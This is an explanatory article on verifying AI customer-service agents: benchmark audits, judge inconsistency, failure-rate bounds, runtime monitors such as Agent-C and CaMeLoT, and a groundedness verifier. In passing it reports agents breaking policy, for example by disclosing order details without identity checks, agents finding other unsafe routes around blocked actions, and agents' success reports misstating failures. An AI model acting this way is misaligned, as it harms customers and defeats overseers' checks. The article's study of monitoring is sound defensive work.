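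Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had measured only about half of the agents' ability. The two averages imply that pass^5 on the faulty tasks was only 1.6%, so almost all the results removed were failures. The original score was certainly too low, but the new one doesn't show how the agents would do on corrected versions of those tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, repaired invalid tasks instead of removing them. The repairs covered six of 50 airline tasks and 12 of 114 shop tasks, so the problem also affects the shop tasks.

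The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues judged five of the 26 tasks that the Princeton study kept to be faulty, including one where a programming error makes the grader reject correct actions. Some of the few tasks that the best models never solved may therefore be impossible. Language models can help find faulty tasks, but they raise many false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, along with 12 that the researchers considered sound.

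Even a correct answer key does not measure whether the customer is satisfied. Zhou and colleagues' participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench marked as failed and about 67% of those it marked as passed. Some of the disagreement must come from faulty tasks in the study. Participants may also miss an error, such as a charge to the wrong card, and an agent that correctly refuses a request passes the test even though the customer doesn't get what they asked for. A company needs to know both whether its agent made the right change and what the customer thought.

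### When the judge is inconsistent

Unlike a program that compares databases, an LLM judge may change its verdict when it grades the same case again. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three attempts on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 verdicts on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 verdicts.

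This inconsistency makes an agent look less reliable than it is. Suppose an agent gives a good reply in every run, but the judge rejects one in ten at random. The agent's true unreliability (U) is 0 and its true pass^8 is 100%. But its recorded success rate is 90%, so over many ten-run tests U averages about 30 and pass^8 is 43%. If the judge grades each reply three times and the majority decides, it rejects only 2.8% of good replies, and pass^8 rises to 80%.

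A tester can measure this effect by having the judge grade the same reply many times, since any variation must come from the judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, did this with GPT-4o mini. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the full range of the models' scores, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

Grading a reply several times doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. If the judge always rejects a good reply, the agent gets a U of 0 and a success rate of 0. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that the more consistent of two small judges agreed less with human ratings, even though it repeated its own rating exactly in 97.3% of cases.

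*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same problem in a test of 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable verdicts but favoured answers in one position. Across both orders of each pair, Qwen chose its favoured position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose it close to 50% of the time.

The researchers also warn that agreement rates flatter judges. On MT-Bench, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance:

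κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Chance can't explain the whole difference, however. With two equally common verdicts, p_e is 0.5 and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so the rest of the difference probably comes from ties.

The choice of judge matters more when there is a correct answer. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognize it, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.6% of the time and GPT-4o 66.7%. The Princeton study used GPT-4o to judge safety. That task involved finding broken rules in a trace rather than comparing two answers, but GPT-4o's JudgeBench result is still a reason to have people check the study's safety scores.

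### What simulation can still establish

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments. The case for them is strongest when researchers change one thing and keep the user's messages fixed, as Li and colleagues did when they replaced a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Because the user's messages are the same in both conditions, an unrealistic user can't explain a difference between them, although the difference may be larger or smaller with real users.

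Comparing agents also assumes that switching from simulated users to people would affect all the agents about equally. Neither study with people can test this, because each used a single agent. A result from Kirgis and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the policy when a simulated customer pressed for an exception. An airline with many insistent customers would see a difference between the two agents that is not reflected in their pass^5 scores.

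Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that simulated users are easier to deal with than people, on average over many tasks and with most general-purpose models as the user. Average failure rates in these tests may therefore be a lower bound on the real ones. This bound is unreliable for individual tasks, since people succeeded on some that the simulated customer never completed. It also doesn't hold when the benchmark has wrong answer keys, because these add failures that no customer would experience. In the sharded conversations, the simulated user may be harder to deal with than a person because it rarely objects to a wrong answer.

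It is still unknown whether these tests understate unreliability. People's writing varies more than simulated users' writing, which could make outcomes vary more too, but neither study reports U or pass^k for conversations with people.

A study to settle these questions would need at least two agents, corrected tasks and many people per task, preferably with requests of their own. It should also run new simulated conversations after choosing the tasks, so that chance in the selection doesn't distort the comparison. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulated users, then checking whether the ranking holds with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

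That set can be smaller when the agents' success rates are further apart. If one agent succeeds 65% of the time and another 50%, about 170 independent conversations with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the second agent succeeds 60% of the time instead, the study would need nearly 1,500 conversations with each.

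## What can be verified in a conversation, and against what rules

In τ-bench, a run can pass even if the agent returns Mei Davis's water bottle without asking her to confirm. A shop that requires confirmation would count the same run as a failure. Both verdicts are correct because they are based on different *specifications*. A specification states exactly what a result or a trace must satisfy.

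### The result, the trace and the failure rate

The *result* is what a run leaves behind, such as a changed database or a finished program. A tester verifies it by comparing it with a known correct version or running tests on it. A pass shows that the result is right in the respects the check covers, but not how the agent reached it. For example, if an agent opens another customer's order by mistake and reads out the address, the database doesn't change, so checking the database won't catch the mistake.

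That mistake does appear in the trace. Checking the trace shows whether the recorded steps followed the rules, for example whether the agent opened only the customer's own orders. But if no rule mentions the refund amount, an agent can follow every rule and still refund $45 instead of $54.

The *failure rate* is a property of many runs, so examining a single run cannot verify it. A positive verdict might be "fewer than 1% of runs fail, at 95% confidence". It cannot be used to predict which customer will get a failed run, and any failure the grader missed counts as a success.

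### Why the agent's own report is not verification

Users often see the agent's closing message, which may read "Your refund is on its way", but none of this evidence. The same model did the work and wrote the message, so a mistake in the work easily carries over into the message. If the model misread an error as a confirmation, it will probably report a refund that never happened.

Omissions can be harder to notice than false statements. Suppose a user asks for the best offer among three contracts and one of the files is missing. A report on the other two could mislead the user even if every sentence were accurate. The trace would show the failed attempt to open the third file.

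An agent's report of success is some evidence that it succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs, and reports success after every success and half of its failures, 89% of its success reports are true, but the user can't tell which 11% are false. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls what is missing in such cases a *warrant*, a record separate from the verdict that states what the system guarantees and on what grounds, and that others can check for themselves. A transaction number that the customer can look up is closer to a warrant than the agent's assurance is.

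### One rule and five steps

Rules about a trace often concern order. *Temporal logic* is a notation for such rules. It connects propositions that are true or false at each step with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The Linux kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic* gives the example "always (RAIN imply eventually not RAIN)", which means all rain eventually stops.

The rule "no refund before the customer's identity is confirmed" looks backwards:

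always (refund implies previously confirmed)

If refund(t) means that the agent issues a refund at step t, and confirmed(t) that it confirms the customer's identity at step t, the rule becomes

∀t: refund(t) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: confirmed(t′)

In words, for every step with a refund there is an earlier step with a confirmation. The table applies this to a short trace:

| Step | Event | Refund at this step? | Confirmed earlier? | Rule |
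|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for a refund | no | no | holds |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order | no | no | holds |
| 3 | The agent issues the refund | yes | no | broken |
| 4 | The agent confirms the customer's identity | no | no | stays broken |
| 5 | The agent says the refund is on its way | no | yes | stays broken |

The rule holds at steps 1 and 2 because it restricts only refunds. The agent breaks it at step 3, and the confirmation at step 4 comes too late to undo the violation. If the agent swapped steps 3 and 4, the trace would satisfy the rule throughout. The final database would be the same either way, so checking only the result would not distinguish the two traces.

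The rule needs one more detail when a conversation concerns several people. If a woman calls about her own order and her husband's, confirming her identity should not unlock his refund. The specification then has to name the customer c:

∀t ∀c: refund(t, c) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: confirmed(t′, c)

*Guardrails*, programs that block forbidden actions, often can't enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that many of them examine only the tool call the agent is about to make. That is enough to enforce a limit on the size of a refund, but not to check whether someone confirmed the customer's identity in an earlier step.

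### What a monitor can decide during a run

*Runtime verification* means checking a trace against a specification during the run. The program that does this, called a *monitor*, has access only to the steps so far. It can detect a violation of the rule "the agent never issues a refund before confirming the customer's identity" as soon as the agent issues a refund without that confirmation, because no later step can undo the violation.

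A monitor can confirm the rule "the customer eventually receives the refund" when the refund arrives, but it can't refute the rule, however long it waits. After five steps without a refund, or five hundred, the next step may still bring one. The monitor can refute a "never" rule as soon as it is broken, but can't confirm it until the run is over.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the rule requires a refund within ten steps of approval, the monitor can report a violation when the tenth step passes without a refund. The end of the conversation can also serve as a deadline, although a customer may come back the next day and continue.

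Checking a complete plan in advance is another way to show that it breaks a rule requiring something to happen eventually. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its plan as a short program, and a checker examines every path through it before any tool runs. In one example, an agent that handles security alerts has to disconnect a compromised computer from the network, and the checker rejected a plan that never did so. It caught all seven of the faulty plans the researchers wrote by hand, each of which broke a different rule. A simplified version of an existing system that judges one call at a time caught only one. The researchers expected this because they had chosen rules beyond its capabilities.

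The method suits tasks that an agent can plan from beginning to end. In customer service, the next step usually depends on what the customer says, so there is seldom a complete plan to check. The checker also treats both branches of every condition as possible, so it may reject a plan that would have been safe in practice.

### Agent-C

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C, a monitor that stops forbidden tool calls before they run, and tested it on τ-bench. In one shop task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera. Under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model to judge whether the agent is following the policy, the agent looked up her order and disclosed its details without first verifying her identity.

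In Agent-C, the developer writes the policy in a small rule language. "Forall" restricts every call to a tool, and "Exists" requires at least one call. "Before" requires another call earlier, "After" requires another call later, and "Seq" requires two calls in a given order. In Sofia Li's case, a "Before" rule allows the agent to look up an order only if the agent has already searched for the customer by email, the search succeeded, and the customer found owns the order. The trace may not show who owns an order, so the tools' developers supply small functions that read such facts from the database.

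Agent-C translates each rule into logic. A "Before" rule becomes

∀t: (tool at t is P and φ₁ holds) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: (tool at t′ is P′ and φ₂ holds)

P is the restricted tool, and P′ is the tool the agent must call first. The conditions φ₁ and φ₂ can refer to details such as the order number. This has the same form as the refund rule, with these conditions added.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The call may run only if some continuation of the trace would satisfy every rule. This blocks a refund without an earlier confirmation, because no continuation can add an earlier step. A call that requires a later step can run, because the agent may still take that step. Agent-C therefore checks again when the model tries to finish, and ends the run in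 an error state if a required call is still missing.

If a call fails the test, Agent-C discards it and has the model try again. With open models, it can go back to the start of the call and generate a different one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. On the shop tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded 42.1% of the time when Agent-C went back to the start of the call and 36.5% when it sent the whole prompt again. Sending the whole prompt again also produced about two thirds more output. Conformance to the rules was 100% with both methods.

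### Full conformance beside task success

The researchers ran the 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks three times each, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user. *Conformance* is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. Success here requires both a correct outcome and conformance. All figures are percentages:

| Agent and tasks | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Success alone | Success with Agent-C |
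|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 100 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

The paper's summary gives a lower starting point for Claude, 77.4%, which matches the average over these tasks and 34 more in which the user tries to get something forbidden.

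Agent-C improved success in every row, but by very different amounts. Without Agent-C, Claude broke a rule in 30% of its runs on the airline tasks. Agent-C prevented all of these violations but raised success by only 1.5 percentage points. If the other runs went as before, about one in twenty of the runs that would have broken a rule became a success. For Qwen3-32B on the shop tasks, the same calculation gives nearly one in two. Some of these gains may come from runs that had already reached the right outcome but didn't count as successes because they broke a rule.

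More than half of Claude's airline runs thus obeyed every rule and still failed. Faulty tasks probably explain much of this, since the two audits of τ-bench found errors in about half of the airline tasks. But even on a perfect benchmark, an agent could obey the rules and fail. For example, an agent that called no tools would never break a "Before" rule, but it would fail every task that requires a tool call.

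Stricter enforcement can also reduce the success rate. With AgentSpec, an earlier system of rules for agents, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 38.7% of the airline tasks, slightly more than with Agent-C, though it broke a rule in about a fifth of its runs. Agent-C also took 44% longer per task than the same model running alone.

Blocking unsafe actions can also keep agents from completing their tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one, also on τ-bench, that blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents in that study completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers call this the *verifier tax* and warn that the evidence for it comes from this one study. Agent-C may avoid much of this problem by having the model look for a permitted call instead of just refusing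 the forbidden one, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### What the 100% covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that every Agent-C run that ends normally satisfies the specification. The measured compliance rate of 100% therefore confirms that the software behaves as proved. It is not evidence that the specification matches the shop's policy or that the facts fed into it are true.

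One of their examples shows how a rule can be looser than the policy it is meant to enforce. The policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The printed rule accepts the original method or any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't require the card to exist or to belong to the customer. In τ-bench this does little harm, because the tools reject payment methods that are missing from the customer's profile. A shop whose tools lacked this check could send a refund to a stranger's gift card and still record full conformance.

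A rule can also be too strict. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and ZIP code, but the printed rule for looking up an order mentions only the email search. Without a second rule for name and ZIP code, Agent-C would wrongly turn away customers who use that method. The success rate would fall, but conformance would stay at 100%.

The recorded facts also have limits. Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the database during a run, which may be false in a busy shop. A successful email search shows that the address belongs to the owner of the order, but the person typing it could be someone else. To enforce the rule that customers must confirm changes, the researchers added a tool called "action_confirmed", which only records the customer's approval in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so the check again depends on the agent's own account.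 If the agent takes "Hmm, OK, what would that cost?" for a yes, the trace will contain an approval that the customer never gave.

CaMeLoT has a similar gap. Its rule "Human approval before strong action" only requires the agent to have called the tool that requests approval. The model plan calls that tool and disconnects the computer on the next line, so unless the tool itself waits for approval, the plan satisfies the rule even if the human refuses.

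Having a language model write the rules would save labour, but it adds another source of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop policy into Agent-C's language. The generated rules contained unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B had the same conformance and success with them as with the handwritten rules. Dantas and colleagues cite a much worse result for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations had the right meaning.

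Nikolaou and colleagues make the job easier by letting the model choose only from fixed forms, such as "b only after a", which ordinary software turns into logic. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required actions in 85 of 97 tasks. All 182 formulas were well formed, so grammatical errors did not cause the 12 mismatches. A checker will still enforce a well-formed rule that has the wrong meaning.

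### Rules about what the agent says

Many promises in a conversation involve no tool call. A clinic might require its assistant to ask about allergies before it suggests a medicine. TemporalGuard, which Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled presented in July 2026 at a conference on AI verification, applies temporal rules to the messages themselves. According to Kekatos and colleagues, it turns messages into propositions and checks rules about the past against them. The clinic's rule would be

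always (suggests medicine implies previously asked about allergies)

The logic is the same as for refunds, but the propositions are harder to establish. A program can determine with certainty that an agent called the refund tool. Deciding whether "Is there anything I should know before we go on?" counts as asking about allergies requires interpretation, and if the interpretation is wrong, an exact rule can't correct it.

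Rules about the past are particularly sensitive to detecting events that didn't happen. Suppose the software wrongly detects a question about allergies in 1% of messages. If these errors are independent, it will make at least one in 18% of 20-message conversations. A single error satisfies "previously asked" for the rest of the conversation, so the monitor will allow every later suggestion. Missing a real question does less harm, because the assistant can ask again.

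A clinic could reduce the risk by having its assistant ask about allergies through a form. The monitor would then check for a completed form, which is as easy to recognize as a tool call.

### Bounding the failure rate

A monitor judges the run in front of it. To find out how often runs fail, a tester needs many of them, and even a series without a single failure leaves some doubt. If an agent fails with probability q and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is

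(1 − q)^n

The tester can rule out any q that would make such a clean series very unlikely. At 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The largest failure rate that remains possible is therefore the solution of (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
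|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, this method will lead to a false statement less than 5% of the time, because the agent will rarely complete all 300 runs without failing. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

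The tester has to decide in advance which series of runs will count. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the tester runs ten such series and reports only the best one, the chance that at least one has no failures rises to about 40%.

Repeating a few tasks also makes the bound invalid, though less obviously. Suppose an agent always solves 90% of the requests a shop receives and never solves the rest, so its failure rate is 10%. If a tester draws ten requests at random and runs each one 30 times, there is a 35% chance that the agent can solve all ten, in which case all 300 runs succeed. The formula would then put the failure rate below 1%. The correct bound is 26%, the one for ten runs, because the 29 repeats of each request added no information.

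Most agents are less extreme, but the error always goes in the same direction. If q now stands for the failure rate on a randomly drawn task, E for the average over tasks, M for the number of tasks and R for the number of runs of each, then

P(no failures) = (E[(1 − q)^R])^M ≥ (1 − E[q])^(M × R)

The simple formula uses the right-hand side. The two sides are equal only if R is 1 or every task has the same failure rate. Otherwise, a series with no failures is more likely than the formula gives, and the bound on the failure rate is too low. For a given number of runs, a tester who wants to bound the overall failure rate should draw a new task for every run. Repeats are still needed to measure how consistent the agent is on each task.

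The bound also applies only to the population from which the tasks came. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of simple requests and 8% of complicated ones. If 5% of requests are complicated, its overall failure rate is just under 0.9%. If a new returns policy raises that share to 25%, the failure rate rises to 2.4%, even though the agent is the same. A change in customers can have the same effect, because an agent may serve some groups less well than others, as Seshadri and colleagues found.

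A grader that misses failures weakens the bound too. If it catches only 60% of them, 300 clean verdicts show that the rate of detected failures is below 1%, but the true rate could be nearly 1.7%.

Trace rules are more practical here because they can be checked without knowing the correct outcome in advance. To grade a result as τ-bench does, someone has to work out that outcome beforehand, which is rarely possible for a request a customer has just made. A shop can apply the rule about refunds and identity to every real conversation and keep counting violations as its customers and their requests change.

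## Checking whether a reply still rests on what was said

An assistant can follow every rule about tool calls and still base its reply on something the user has taken back. A reply is *grounded* in a conversation if every claim that supports it has been put forward and not since withdrawn or refuted.

Whether a reply is grounded in what the user said is a separate question from whether it is true. Suppose the user in the house-resale conversation misremembers the $50,000 repairs as $5,000. The model then correctly calculates a profit of $115,000 from what the user said, but Josh made only $70,000. Now suppose the user gives the right figure and then writes, "Forget the $50,000, that may be from another house". If the model still reports a profit of $70,000, its answer is no longer grounded, even if it later turns out to be correct.

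Groundedness also differs from agreement with an outside source. Many existing methods test that agreement by comparing a claim with the document the model cites. If the user says to ignore last year's price list, a reply can quote it accurately and still be ungrounded. A grounded reply can also be irrelevant. "Josh paid $80,000 for the house" is grounded, but it doesn't answer a question about his profit.

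### From messages to a map of claims

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, University of Liverpool, May 2026, since revised) describes a system that checks groundedness during a conversation, a form of runtime verification applied to claims instead of tool calls. The researchers argue that a model can't guarantee its own groundedness, so a separate program should keep an explicit record of what the conversation has established.

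A language model, called the Interpreter, reads each new message and turns it into one or more of eight operations. An ordinary program then applies them to a map of claims:

| Operation | Example | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "Logins are failing." | adds an active claim with no supports |
| Hypothesize | "Maybe the login tokens expire too early." | adds an active claim, linked to its supports |
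| Support | "The timing fits." | links more evidence to an existing claim |
| Undermine | "But that would give a different error." | adds an attack on the claim and weakens it |
| Revise | "No, that's not the cause." | marks the claim as abandoned |
| Expand awareness | "The database alert is really about the cache." | adds a new concept, but no claim |
| Resolve | "Confirmed, that's the bug." | marks the claim as resolved |
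| Question | "Why is traffic so high?" | adds an open question and changes no claim |

Each claim has its own record, with an identifier, the speaker, a status and links to the records that support it. Active and resolved claims are in good standing, while weakened and abandoned ones are not. The program never deletes a record, so it can still show why the group dropped an idea.

To check a reply, the software starts from the record that makes the same claim and follows the support links from record to record. The reply is grounded if

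Dep*(r) ⊆ S_t

where r is the reply's record, Dep*(r) is the set containing r and every record the walk reaches, and S_t is the set of records in good standing at turn t. If any record on the way has lost its standing, or if the reply has no record at all, the program rejects the reply. The developer can then have the model try again or pass the case to a person.

### Withdrawing one of four claims

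The researchers wrote a conversation in which three engineers look for the cause of a system failure. A shortened version needs only four claims:

1. Alice observes that the website is rejecting login tokens as expired.
2. Bob observes that the cache, a temporary data store that several services share, is refusing connections.
3. Alice suggests, on the basis of claim 1, that a bug gives new tokens an expiry time in the past, so browsers keep retrying.
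4. Carol suggests, on the basis of claims 2 and 3, that these retries are overloading the cache.

At this point, the program would accept a reply that makes any of the four claims. Then Alice writes, "Sorry, those log entries are from last week." The Interpreter classifies this as Revise, and the program marks claim 1 as abandoned.

To find out what else is affected, the program first collects the claims that rest directly on claim 1, then adds those that rest on the claims it has collected, until it finds no more:

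X_0 = {3}

X_1 = {3, 4}

X_2 = {3, 4}

| Claim | Rests on | Status | A reply that makes this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tokens rejected as expired | nothing | abandoned | rejected |
| 2. Cache refusing connections | nothing | active | accepted |
| 3. Bug in the expiry time | 1 | active | rejected |
| 4. Retries overload the cache | 2 and 3 | active | rejected |

Claims 3 and 4 stay active because the program reports which claims a withdrawal affects but doesn't change their status. It still rejects both, because the walk from either one reaches claim 1, which Bob withdrew. The bug may still exist, but the engineers no longer have the evidence that led them to suspect it. If Bob had withdrawn claim 2 instead, the program would have rejected claim 4 but not claim 3.

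Looking only one link back would miss claim 4. In a test on 64 scenarios from RECON, a benchmark of case files that come with their dependency links, a one-step search found the complete set of affected steps in 13 scenarios, and the full search found it in all 64. GPT-4o got 61 right when given the complete list of links, and its three wrong answers each included one extra step. A language model can therefore do this search almost as well as the program once the links are explicit, but it costs about $0.13 per question, while the program needs less than a microsecond of computing.

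### What the proofs cover

He and colleagues prove four properties of the map:

- The program accepts a reply exactly when every record it reaches from that reply is in good standing.
- When someone withdraws a claim, the program finds every claim that rests on it through recorded links, and no others.
- Both searches take time at most proportional to the number of records plus the number of links.
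- No claim in good standing is the target of a recorded attack, so no two such claims attack each other.

The last property follows from the operations. Only Undermine and Revise can add an attack, and both leave the target out of good standing. Resolve requires a claim with no recorded attack, and no operation restores good standing once a claim has lost it.

All four properties concern the map, so they apply to the conversation only if the map matches it. For example, standing claims can contradict each other even when the map contains no attacks. If a user says that a report is due on Friday and later says it is due on Monday, without withdrawing the first date, the rules treat the second date as another observation. Both dates then stay active, and the program would accept either in a reply.

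The rule that nothing regains its standing can also cause false alarms. Suppose Alice undermines claim 3 because of an error code and then realizes that she misread it. Claim 3 stays weakened. Someone can propose the same idea again in a new record, but claim 4 still links to the old record, so the program will keep rejecting claim 4.

### Two supports for one claim

The idea of tracing recorded reasons is nearly 50 years old. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that records the justifications for its beliefs so that it can update them efficiently when it retracts a hypothesis. A *truth maintenance system* is a separate module that keeps these records and makes these updates for a larger reasoning program. He et al. name Doyle's longer 1979 paper as the origin of their method.

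Such systems can handle a claim that has several independent justifications. Let J_1, …, J_m be sets of supports, each sufficient on its own. A truth maintenance system keeps the claim if

all the supports in at least one J_i stand

whereas the Liverpool verifier accepts it only if

all the supports in J_1 ∪ … ∪ J_m stand

Suppose Bob's monitoring graph and Carol's connection test each show that the cache is down, and Carol then finds that she tested the wrong machine. Bob's graph is still enough to support the conclusion, but the verifier rejects the conclusion because Carol's test was also recorded as support for it and is no longer valid.

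Under this rule, extra evidence makes the verifier more likely to reject a claim. If each support has an independent 5% chance of being withdrawn, the verifier will reject a claim with one support 5% of the time and a claim with four supports 19% of the time. If any one of the four is sufficient, the verifier should reject the claim only when all four are withdrawn, which would happen less than once in 100,000 cases.

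The strict rule isn't necessary for speed. McAllester (1990) explains in *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of these systems, that a program can work out the consequences of a set of premises in linear time if the constraints have a simple "or" form. "If these supports hold, the claim holds" can take that form, even when a claim has several such rules. The computation can take exponential time in a design that instead calculates every minimal set of premises for every claim in advance. The Interpreter's task is probably harder, since it would have to decide whether two supports are each sufficient or only sufficient together, and people seldom say which they mean.

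The verifier is also more lenient than a truth maintenance system about circular justifications. McAllester prohibits them, but the proof by He and colleagues allows them, and the program only avoids visiting the same record twice. If two active hypotheses support each other and nothing else supports either, the program will accept both.

### Results with structured updates and raw text

The researchers' main experiments use the map to select facts for a question-answering model and measure how often its answers are correct. They don't test whether the program accepts and rejects the right replies.

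One benchmark, the FactConsolidation part of MemoryAgentBench, supplies a long list of numbered facts, of which later entries replace 35% to 40%. The questions ask for current values. A *single-hop* question needs one fact, and a *multi-hop* question needs a chain of them. Five models answered under several conditions:

- The model received the raw text and no other help.
- With retrieval, software selected the facts most similar to the question from the whole text, including outdated ones.
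- With the verifier, the selection came only from facts in good standing. The benchmark supplied the updates in structured form, so the program needed no Interpreter.
- In a further run with the verifier, GPT-4o had to extract the updates from the raw text.

In the latest version of the paper, single-hop accuracy was 94% to 98% with the verifier and structured updates, compared with 46% to 95% with retrieval. An earlier version, with slightly different figures, gives these results for each model, in percent:

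| Answering model | Single-hop, retrieval | Single-hop, verifier | Multi-hop, retrieval | Multi-hop, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3 | 93.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 98.0 | 6.5 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 96.8 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.7 | 98.3 | 8.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 97.5 | 13.0 | 30.5 |

The single-hop gain is large for weak models and small for GPT-4o, which can usually identify the current fact from the numbering. All five models are now old, and stronger ones might gain even less on single-hop questions. The method doesn't combine facts for the model, so GPT-4o answered fewer than a third of the multi-hop questions correctly even with outdated facts removed.

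In each scenario of the other main benchmark, ReviseQA, the model answers a question about the same conclusion after each of seven edits to the premises. In the earlier version, GPT-4o got all seven answers right in 34.8% of 930 scenarios with the verifier, 24.2% with retrieval and 16.1% on its own.

When GPT-4o extracted the updates from raw text, it recorded 99.9% of the replacements in ReviseQA and 98.9% of those in FactConsolidation, and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the runs with structured updates. This is good evidence that a model can fill in the map when the text states each change plainly. But a list of numbered facts is much easier to process than a conversation in which people hint, joke and change their minds.

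Extraction also uses many tokens. GPT-4o used about 97,000 to process a text of 6,000 tokens. Each question afterwards needed a prompt of fewer than 200 tokens, so after about 16 questions the system had used fewer tokens in total than it would have by rereading the whole text for each question.

The latest version adds tests on BEAM, a benchmark with questions about long conversations. There the verifier improved answers only when the question depended on a revised premise. The verifier works by removing outdated claims, so it can't help when none of the relevant claims are outdated. A developer would need to know how often users revise what they have said before deciding whether the verifier is worth the overhead.

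A small pilot tested an early version on less tidy conversations. The map helped with none of the five questions about long chat histories and made two answers worse. In one case, a user's loan pre-approval had changed to $400,000, but the map supplied the old figure of $350,000. The pilot used GPT-4o-mini for extraction, so a stronger Interpreter might have caught the change.

### How well models fill in the map

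The debugging conversation is a harder test for the Interpreter, because the engineers talk more naturally. In the earlier version, He and colleagues had four models classify its 13 turns. A classification is an exact match if the model finds every operation in the turn and adds no others. Four turns are decisive because a claim changes status there or a new concept enters the conversation. The table gives the percentage of exact matches:

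| Interpreter | All turns, operation names only | All turns, definitions and map | Decisive turns, operation names only | Decisive turns, definitions and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 63 | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 52 | 0 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 32 | 0 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 29 | 10 | 0 |

Definitions of the operations and a summary of the current map helped the two stronger models a lot. Even so, neither classified more than half of the decisive turns correctly, and the later checks depend most on those turns. Scores were higher with partial credit, and Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 of 0.91 over all turns and 0.83 at the decisive ones. Newer models would probably do better, but the paper doesn't test any on this task.

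In one decisive turn, Carol asks whether the retries might be exhausting the cache, instead of the cache causing the login failures. Her message is phrased as a question, but it proposes a new hypothesis and rejects an old one. An Interpreter that classifies it as Question would wrongly leave all claims unchanged.

The links between claims are also hard to extract. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.60 on them when it worked within the verifier and 0.34 when the researchers asked it for the links directly. A missing link can lead the program to accept a reply it should reject. In the four-claim example, if the Interpreter fails to link claim 4 to claim 3, claim 4 will remain in place after Alice's withdrawal.

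He et al. conclude that recognizing withdrawn statements matters more than finding links. They introduced errors into the map and tested it on 50 candidate replies. Wrong statuses reduced accuracy on outdated claims from 100% to 27%, while adding or removing links made no difference. But in 88% of these cases the program reached its verdict before following any link, so the test provides little evidence about how much links matter.

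The same 50 replies are the only direct test of whether the verifier accepts and rejects replies correctly. In an early version of the paper, the verifier and GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, each got 49 right. GPT-4o's one error was to accept a plausible recommendation that rested on an abandoned hypothesis, which the verifier rejected. The verifier can therefore catch an error that an LLM judge misses, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

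### Is the conversation now verifiable?

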